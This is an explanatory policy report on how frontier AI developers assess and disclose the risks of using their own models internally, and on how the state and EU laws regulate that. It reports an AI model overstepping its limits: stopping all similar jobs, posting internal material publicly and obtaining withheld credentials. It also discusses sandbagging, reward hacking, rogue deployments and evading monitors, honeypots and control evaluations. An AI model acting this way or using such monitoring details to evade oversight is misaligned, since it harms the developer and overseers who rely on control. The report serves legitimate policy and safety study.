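# Internal Risk Reporting and Disclosure Rules for Advanced AI Developers

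## What internal risk reports are and why they exist

In an internal risk report, a company that builds advanced AI models assesses the severe harm those models could do while its own staff use them, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Some companies write these reports under their own policies. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the most capable level) to assess such risks and report on them to regulators or the public.

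The AI developer Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. During those six weeks, the company used its strongest model yet internally, and the only outsiders who could examine it were some invited testers and pilot users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the announcement, describes a precaution the company had not taken with earlier models. Anthropic kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a small team ran about a dozen quick checks. The team found no evidence of coherent hostile goals, and research leaders lifted the block.

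Over the following weeks, staff recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test job, and it stopped every similar job running in the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material to a public web page against the user's wishes. In several cases it obtained passwords or access keys that the company had deliberately withheld. Nearly all the incidents involved early versions of the model, and Anthropic ultimately judged the risk manageable. But the company admitted that the 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviour, and that it had not known how risky these versions were when it started using them.

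### Models, agents, evaluations and safeguards

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI can do at a given time. The laws define it mainly by the computing power used to train it. On its own, such a model produces text. It becomes an AI agent when a company connects it to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a code repository, and lets it carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that staff used the model extensively as an agent, sometimes with little human interaction.

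A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including things its developer doesn't want it used for. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 categories of crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, and asked it to turn them into a working attack. The model had five attempts per category, 250 in all. Each attempt scored zero for no progress, a half for partial control and one for running code of the model's choosing. Mythos Preview reliably produced working attacks, whereas the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts on the same flaws. For some tests, evaluators use a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure.

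Safeguards are measures to keep a model's abilities from causing harm. They include training the model to refuse, automatically blocking certain requests, limiting who may use the model, monitoring what agents do, and protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Developers use capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. One common threshold is the point at which a model could significantly help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found such thresholds in nine of twelve company policies.

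### Why internal use carries its own risks

Keeping a model in-house removes some dangers, such as misuse by outsiders, but adds others. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) trace these added dangers to the strength of the models, missing filters, access to sensitive systems and a lack of outside oversight.

Staff at AI developers usually work with stronger models than the public has. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. This gap has probably shortened (METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, though OpenAI may have used it for longer), but some models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which appeared stronger than its best released model. Staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it,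 as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A law or policy that takes effect only at release would never apply to such a model.

Developers also often use weaker filters internally. Researchers need helpful-only versions for testing, but some gaps are so large that they are hard to justify as research. For example, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

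Access matters more than either of these once agents do much of the work. An ordinary customer's agent has no access to the system that trains the next model, but at Anthropic, Mythos Preview worked on research, model training, security and safeguards. The model had no authority to change access controls. Even so, Anthropic wrote that it could not rely on limited permissions to rule out any of the routes to harm it had studied, including poisoned training data and hidden weaknesses in code. A fault introduced in that work could pass into later models and into the tests the company uses to judge them.

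Customers, academics and hostile testers start using a model within hours of its release. Before then, outsiders see little, and scrutiny depends on the developer. Practice has varied widely. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, one company said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, and another said it required the same effort for internal as for external use. OpenAI said that models at its "Critical" capability level would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it released them, and that it had no such model yet.

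### A model acting on its own, and an employee misusing it

Harm from internal use can start with the model or with a person. A model may take harmful action on its own initiative, for instance by underperforming on a safety test to hide an ability, copying its own weights out of the company, or tampering with the training of its successor. The underlying fault is usually called misalignment, a tendency to pursue aims the developer did not intend. Misalignment does not include plain errors, such as writing buggy code because a task is too hard.

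A better-aligned model can still pose more risk. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released and also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk, because people give a more capable model harder work and watch it less closely. The company compared it to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that they could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected that to change considerably within months. The concern is no longer only theoretical, since an internal research model was central to OpenAI's part in the 2026 Hugging Face breach.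 US Representative Greg Casar has pressed Anthropic about that incident in connection with the company's own tests.

A person with privileged access may instead steal a model, alter it or use it to commit crimes, perhaps with help from a foreign government. Delaney and colleagues point out that AI worsens this old problem in two ways, because the model is both a powerful tool for a malicious employee and a valuable target for theft. The damage, such as sabotaged research, a large cyberattack or stolen weights, may look the same as when a model acts alone. Companies guard against the model by testing and monitoring it, and against insiders by vetting staff and restricting who can log in. They have a stronger reason to keep the precautions against insiders secret, since publishing how they watch employees would help a malicious one avoid detection. Delaney and colleagues therefore want developers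 to send that material to regulators in a confidential annex.

### Five documents that readers confuse

Developers produce several kinds of safety document, with overlapping contents and similar names.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What prompts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer, usually with approval from senior management or the board | The public, staff and regulators | A company policy or a law; the developer revises it from time to time |
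| System card | The developer's research and safety teams | Customers, researchers and the press | The launch of a major model |
| Risk report | The developer's own specialists, with approval from its executives | Staff, the board and the public, often with redactions | A regular date, or a markedly riskier model |
| Confidential summary | The developer | A regulator | A schedule under the law |
| Incident report | The developer | A regulator | A specific harmful or dangerous event |

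A risk report contains a judgement about actual models, whereas a safety framework sets out rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a framework that lists capability thresholds, describes the safeguards the company plans at each, and commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

System cards and risk reports are easy to confuse because both contain test results and conclusions about danger. Anthropic uses a system card for one new model and a risk report for all its models and safeguards. Mythos Preview did not fit this division well. Anthropic published a system card for it without releasing it generally, and added the *Alignment Risk Update* because the most capable model in its latest risk report was Opus 4.6. For six weeks, staff were using a model that the published risk assessment did not cover. Under the July 2026 version of its policy,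 Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, so a slow or lenient internal assessor can still delay the report.

Under California's law, developers periodically send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is one of four kinds of disclosure that the law firm Mayer Brown lists in *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). Developers can tell a regulator things they would not publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving the public high-level descriptions of what internal models do and reserving details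 of safeguards and computing power for regulators and trusted outsiders. It also notes that California's law does not specify what information about internal deployments developers must disclose.

An incident report describes something that has already happened, while the other documents mostly estimate what could happen, although they may use past mishaps as evidence. A developer can describe an agent's misbehaviour in a system card even when it does not qualify as a "critical safety incident", the legal category of events that must be reported to the state.

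### From promises to law

Company policy came before legislation. Developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that leading developers would now publish frameworks if they had not already done so. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, regretted that the text did not mention internal deployment, though the signatories did promise to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus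 on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act has largely the same text, and the European Union's Code of Practice deals with internal use less directly. The companies' frameworks served as a foundation for these rules, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. As a result, the two state laws, as Delaney and colleagues observe, make a developer follow its own plan for managing risk but set no minimum standard for that plan.

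### The company as its own witness

Each of the five documents comes from the company whose conduct it describes, because the developer has the logs, the unreleased models and the staff who saw those models fail. An outsider would need months and extensive cooperation to learn as much. At Anthropic, internal specialists draft the risk report, and the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether the assessment is adequate.

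The same company has reasons to make the risk look small. Charnock and colleagues mention that admitting to highly autonomous agents or thin human oversight could attract regulators, and that details of internal use could help competitors. Anthropic concedes that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Such pressure can affect an assessment even if nobody lies, because so much of the assessment now rests on judgement. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most concrete tests that those tests could no longer measure its limits, and the company fell back on trends and staff impressions, which it called "inherently subjective".

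Companies sometimes report against their own interest. Anthropic published the failures of its 24-hour review, and in August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incident disclosures. But readers can't tell what a company left out or failed to notice. Even METR, which had unusual access to four developers, had to let any of them withdraw silently from its study. It is therefore unclear whether such reports can reveal a danger before it does harm.

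## What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53 is the oldest of the three state laws and, until January 2027, the only one in force. A company's obligations under it depend on how much computation it uses to train a model and on its revenue. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue, together with its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, including both definitions.

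Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test narrows the law's coverage further, because most of the duties that touch internal use apply only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory that trains a very capable model and sells almost nothing would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to report regularly to the state on how its own staff use the model.

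The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

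### The framework, the transparency report and the summary

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, security for unreleased model weights, and the use of outside assessors. Two of the ten deal with internal use. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

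The second document, the transparency report, is due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and it excludes access given mainly for development or testing. A model that stays inside the company, as Anthropic planned for its Model 2, therefore does not require a transparency report.

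Large developers must also send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. It must cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" and is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and sends to the office in writing. The office accepts these summaries through the same confidential portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them, and they are exempt from public records requests.

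Developers may also redact the documents they publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### What California leaves open

SB 53 requires developers to report "any" assessment of the risks of internal use, but it does not directly require them to carry one out. That duty arises indirectly, because a developer's framework must describe how it assesses those risks and the developer must then follow its framework. A developer that promises a full set of tests before any wide internal use must therefore run them, while one that promises to "consider relevant risks as appropriate" has committed to very little.

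The statute also sets no minimum standard for an assessment once a developer makes one. It does not specify which internal models the assessment must cover, which tests the company must run, how much risk is acceptable or how long the summary should be. Legislators knew this from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for members two days before the legislature's session was due to end. It says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk.

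Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a company has to report only when it has done a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This deters lying but does much less to deter weak assessments, since an honest summary of a weak assessment breaks no rule as long as the company didn't promise a better one in its framework.

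The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers file, but the statute does not require it to review internal-use summaries or expressly allow it to demand the full assessment behind one. The office's yearly report to the legislature covers only incidents. An official who thought a summary was too short would have to persuade the developer to provide more, or rely on the attorney general to conclude that the developer had broken its own framework.

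### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that, among other changes, the amendment replaced a computing-based test for large developers with the $500 million revenue test. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three states use nearly the same definitions and the same ten framework subjects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard.

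The differences lie mostly in what happens to the summaries of internal-use assessments.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Agency that receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
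| Who decides on a schedule other than quarterly | The developer, by written notice | The developer, with the office's agreement | The developer, with the agency's agreement |
| Reports the agency may pass to other parts of government | Incident and whistleblower reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

New York gives its regulator the most discretion. The amended text on the New York State Senate website lets the new office send internal-use summaries to other government bodies and directs it to consider sending them to the attorney general. The office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could in principle set the minimum content that all three statutes lack. In an apparent drafting error, the clause that exempts internal-use assessments from public records requests cites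 section 1421 of the act, although the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422.

The act's geographic scope may leave a larger gap. It applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". This covers released models, since New Yorkers will use them. But if a company trained a model elsewhere and let only its California staff run it, it could argue that the New York law does not apply. That argument would be weaker if anyone used the model in New York. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027, and no court has yet considered the point.

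Illinois has stricter rules than New York on checking compliance and tighter limits on sharing information. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028 and show it unredacted material. The auditor examines whether the developer complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, including the duty to send summaries, which is different from deciding whether the developer judged its risks correctly. As the statute is worded, the duty to send summaries begins with the rest of the act in January 2027, a year before Illinois requires a framework that describes how to assess internal use. Developers already covered by California's law will have such a framework anyway.

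Illinois, like California, does not include internal-use summaries among the documents its agencies may share. Arnold and Llerena find this hard to understand, because these summaries are among the documents most likely to contain information that matters for national security, and a state emergency agency has little authority or expertise to act on it. Their criticism is fair, but the reason for the restriction is also clear. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and companies may write less if they expect one. New York's approach seems the better compromise, because it allows sharing within government and keeps the shared documents exempt from public records requests.

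### The European Union's model report

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the Act has no revenue test. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that decline to sign it must satisfy the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by other means.

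Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a company gives the AI Office a model report when it puts a model on the market. Three measures set out the core of it:

- Measure 7.1 requires a description of the model, including how the company developed it and how it has used it or expects to use it. This extends to use in building, overseeing or evaluating other models.
- Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins the company has allowed. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and how it decided to proceed.
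- Measure 7.3 requires the evidence, such as the results of the company's risk analysis and model evaluations, and the safeguards it has put in place.

Measure 7.2 of the European Code requires a developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and to identify the circumstances in which that argument would no longer hold, which gives officials something specific to check later. The developer still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Code is stricter about the form of the argument than about the level of safety. No American state has a similar requirement. In California, a developer can submit a summary that lists tests and scores without arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

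The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. It must keep what it receives confidential, and the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the Act allows the EU to share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. American officials might therefore learn about an American company's model from the EU before they learn about it from California's government.

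It is disputed whether these rules apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The argument against coverage is that the Act attaches duties to placing a model on the European market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a company's own model should not count as placed on the market if it serves only internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

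Some of the same text also supports coverage. An internal model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot, or generates the data that trains it, is arguably essential to a service for others. Article 55 refers to risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Companies must also notify the Commission soon after they know that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can be months before release. If a model later reaches customers, the practical difference is when its internal use gets reported, since Measure 7.1 eventually brings that use into the report. The question is harder for a model that never goes on sale, because the narrower reading fits the Act's wording better but the broader one better fits its purpose.

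### What fell away after SB 1047

California nearly enacted a much stronger law, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to a Carnegie Endowment survey of state bills (2025), it would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have regulated conduct as well as disclosure. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, a yearly independent audit. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, they could not have released it or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban would have covered ordinary work by their own staff.

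According to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), Newsom objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He then convened a working group of academics, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out principles without backing any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own precautions and the state can check them. Wiener based SB 53 on the report. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented SB 53 as turning developers' voluntary commitments into law, so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage.

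The new bill's sponsors also narrowed it to meet opponents' objections. They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists another change that is more relevant to this report. An earlier version would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internally used models, but the final version requires confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead. California therefore gave up audits twice, first with the veto and again in the 2025 amendments. Illinois has now adopted an audit requirement that starts two years earlier than the one California dropped in 2025.

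### The argument over light rules

Supporters of the lighter approach point to the lack of evidence about which rules work. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence for later rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes disclosure as the information infrastructure for future policy.

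The second argument is flexibility. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October comparison of the three state laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Claude Mythos Preview outgrew many of the company's most concrete tests, and a statute that had named those tests in 2024 would now require developers to run them for little benefit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds signs of a wider consensus around published safety frameworks, even as the federal government has opposed state regulation.

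SB 53 gives the government few ways to verify what companies claim about the risks of internal use, although Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims about their risks. For internal use, the law requires no audit, imposes no duty to review the summaries, and states no right to see the information behind them. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Its contributors know the system closely. The report discloses that one now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and that an adviser has joined OpenAI.

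The case for collecting evidence first also depends on the evidence being usable, so it supports setting a minimum standard of evidence. If one company summarises an assessment of every internal model and another summarises a few tests of its best one, officials can't compare the two or follow a trend. If the summaries stay within one agency, the legislators who are supposed to write better rules will not see them.

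Without naming particular tests, that standard could require a developer to list the internal models it assessed and those it did not, date each assessment, explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and identify what would change that judgment. These requirements would go out of date slowly, and Measure 7.2 already contains two of them. They would also largely avoid the objection about flexibility, which is strong against prescribed tests and fixed limits.

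### Changes pending in December 2026

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". This partly addresses a criticism of SB 1047, recorded by the Carnegie Endowment, that a fixed computing threshold would soon go out of date. The legislature would still have to change the law to adopt any recommendation.

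Congress could supersede the laws of all three states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have set state laws aside for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set national standards for transparency, incident reporting, independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal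 government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

None of these proposals had become law by early December, and the House bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January. Even a federal law that did not override state laws could displace some state reporting, because each state lets developers follow an approved federal standard instead of its own. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to submit the internal-use summaries. In Illinois, it covers the whole act. The federal standard must include comparable audits and incident reporting, but the Illinois act does not expressly require it to include summaries of internal-use risk.

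## What a report contains and when it is due

The state laws leave the contents of an internal-use summary almost entirely to the developer. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a standard in April 2026 to fill that gap. They wrote it for the safety teams who prepare these reports, and designed it so that one document would satisfy California, New York and the EU. Developers who followed it would report considerably more than any of the three requires.

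Under this standard, a developer builds a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Delaney and colleagues ask only for a full account of the available evidence, set out so that a critic can see which claim each piece supports, although in some industries "safety case" implies something close to proof. The developer makes separate arguments about a model acting on its own and about an employee misusing it.

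Both arguments cover means, motive and opportunity. Means are the skills needed to cause the harm and to hide it. Motive is an inclination to cause harm, which for a model refers only to how it tends to behave. Opportunity is a chance to act undetected, given the permissions, monitoring and other safeguards in place. Serious harm requires all three, so strong evidence that one is missing would be enough in principle. The standard still calls for evidence on each, because any single line of defence may be weaker than it looks.

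### Evidence about the model

The evidence on means starts with test scores. Delaney and colleagues suggest hard public benchmarks, such as the mathematics problems in FrontierMath, and tests of long engineering tasks, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which are closer to the work that internal agents do. They also ask for figures that only the company has, including the share of engineering tasks in its own code that the model can complete and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by models rather than people. Public benchmarks can't show how well a model works inside one company's systems, where it would do the damage. Further tests cover the skills a model would need to misbehave unnoticed, such as recognising when it is being tested or hiding information in ordinary-looking text.

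A low score is good evidence that a model lacks a capability, because a model that can't write a working attack with plenty of help and many attempts is unlikely to manage one in secret. But Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a lack of capability to weaken first, since models keep improving, and extra training or a new tool can make an old score irrelevant at once. A model may also underperform on purpose, which would make the score wrong from the start. Charnock and colleagues note that the strongest models may already be close to the maximum score on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. Once every new model scores near the maximum, a test can't distinguish a small advance from a large one.

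Evaluators assess motive using "honeypots", situations in which a model appears to have an unwatched chance to act against its developer. The report should also describe cases of reward hacking, such as code that passes its tests but doesn't work, and any signs of deception that researchers find in the model's internal activity. Staff should log odd behaviour in everyday use, with a low threshold for what they record. If another company's model has seriously misbehaved, the developer should explain why its own would not, because the likely causes are common across the industry.

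If a model behaves well in 150 honeypots, ordinary statistics rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of bad behaviour above about 2% in similar situations. This bound means little if the model can tell a honeypot from real work, and frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from actual use, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The results also go out of date with each new round of training and may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Delaney and colleagues nevertheless think that motive, the factor developers find hardest to measure, will eventually matter most, because a very capable model with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity.

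Evidence on opportunity describes what the model is allowed to do and who would notice if it did something else. The developer reports which commands the model can run, whether it can widen its own access, how much of its code goes into use without human review, and whether it helps make decisions such as approving a training run. The report should also give the share of known bad actions that automated monitors catch and the monitors' false alarm rate. False alarms matter because a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 daily actions produces 1,000 of them a day, and reviewers will soon stop reading them carefully.

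The most direct test of safeguards is a control evaluation, in which evaluators tell a model to defeat them and count how often it succeeds. Evaluators can also train a deliberately misaligned model and see whether the monitors catch it. Such tests are necessary because safeguards often work less well in practice than their design suggests. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Results like these stop being valid whenever someone changes the monitoring or gives agents new permissions. They also become less reassuring once models are better than the human testers at finding security holes.

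### Evidence about employees

An employee's means are their own skills plus whatever the internal model adds. Researchers can measure that addition with an uplift study, which compares people using the internal model with people using only public tools on tasks relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. These studies take a long time, so Delaney and colleagues require them only after a significant advance in ability. Between studies, developers can report benchmark scores and whether the model refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff. When a rival releases a stronger public model, the internal model adds less by comparison, but a malicious employee is no less dangerous than before.

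The standard's evidence on motive consists of background checks, breaches of security rules, and the number of people the company has flagged as a concern. This is probably the weakest evidence in the scheme. A company that flags nobody may have trustworthy staff or may be bad at noticing problems, and a trained foreign agent will often pass the checks. People's motives also change after they are hired, for example if they fall into debt or someone threatens them.

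The risk of misuse grows with the number of people who have access. If one in 10,000 would misuse a model in a given year, a company that gives 1,000 people access has roughly a 10% chance of at least one case that year. The evidence on opportunity therefore includes how many staff and contractors can query an internal model, retrain it or copy its weights, and how many can use a version without safety filters. It also covers logging, rules that require two people to approve a sensitive operation, and security exercises in which the insider has help from a foreign intelligence service. The access figures go out of date as the company hires, and even complete figures may not be reassuring. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security than it had achieved.

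### Multiplying the three factors

Delaney and colleagues don't ask developers to put a probability on each factor, but an invented example shows how such an argument can go wrong. Suppose a developer wants to know the chance that its coding agent will plant a hidden flaw in the next model's training code this quarter. It estimates a probability of 0.5 that the agent has the skill, 0.02 that it has the inclination, and 0.1 that it gets an unwatched chance:

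0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001

The risk appears to be one in 1,000, but the motive estimate rests on honeypots that the agent may have recognised. If the true motive figure is 0.2, ten times the estimate, the risk is also ten times higher, at one in 100. Measuring the other two factors carefully would not correct this error.

The multiplication also assumes that the factors are independent. If they are not, the second number should be the probability of motive *given* means, and the third the probability of opportunity given both. Suppose that only a skilled agent could have kept a harmful inclination hidden through training. The whole 2% then falls within the half of cases in which the agent has the skill, so the probability of motive given means is 0.04. Suppose also that a skilled agent with bad intentions looks for gaps in the monitoring and finds one half the time:

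0.5 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.01

The risk is again one in 100, although the company's three original estimates may all be correct. Those estimates are compatible with any risk from zero to 0.02, since the combination cannot be more likely than its least likely part. If the motive estimate is too low and the factors are also linked in this way, the risk could be as high as one in ten. Links between factors can also lower the risk. For example, a company that watches a model more closely after worrying test results gives it fewer chances when its motive is most in doubt.

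### Rules for writing the report

Several of the standard's rules guard against falsely precise answers like the one above. A developer should acknowledge uncertainty and bound it where possible. In the example, it would report a range and say that the low figure depends on the agent not recognising its tests. The developer must also present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion. This requirement is useful but easy to meet without seriously testing the conclusion, because the developer chooses the objections and may prefer those it can answer.

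Delaney and colleagues list the kinds of evidence they expect, and a developer that leaves one out should explain why it would be uninformative. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the developer decided against including it or overlooked it. METR gave such an explanation in its assessment of GPT-5, stating that the model's limited abilities as an agent made certain sabotage tests unnecessary. A technical annex should give the prompts, the software around the model and the scoring rules, so that others can repeat the tests.

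The amount of detail depends on how much has changed. A large jump in ability calls for new adversarial tests and uplift studies, while a routine report may mostly reaffirm the previous case, update the figures on access and incidents, and refer to earlier tests that are still valid. Developers may redact the public summary to protect intellectual property or public safety. Delaney and colleagues want developers deciding what to remove to also consider that a misbehaving AI system might use the report to learn how its developer monitors it.

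Evidence about insiders goes only to the regulator, in the confidential annex, for the same reason that companies rarely publish penetration test results (findings from authorised attempts to break into their systems). The secrecy is justified, but it means only officials can challenge this half of the safety case, and California's office has no duty to review what it receives. Delaney and colleagues themselves write that the value of reporting depends on whether regulators can assess the reports.

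### What outsiders need to know

Delaney and colleagues ask developers to argue for a conclusion, while Charnock and colleagues ask them to answer a list of questions in four categories.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores; differences from public models; share of the computing power for running models that goes to internal ones | Early warning of a jump in ability or of automated research | Reveals research strategy; rivals may speed up in response |
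| Usage | Tasks; how long agents run without human steering; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Shows how far an internal failure could spread | Reveals how the company works; may attract regulators |
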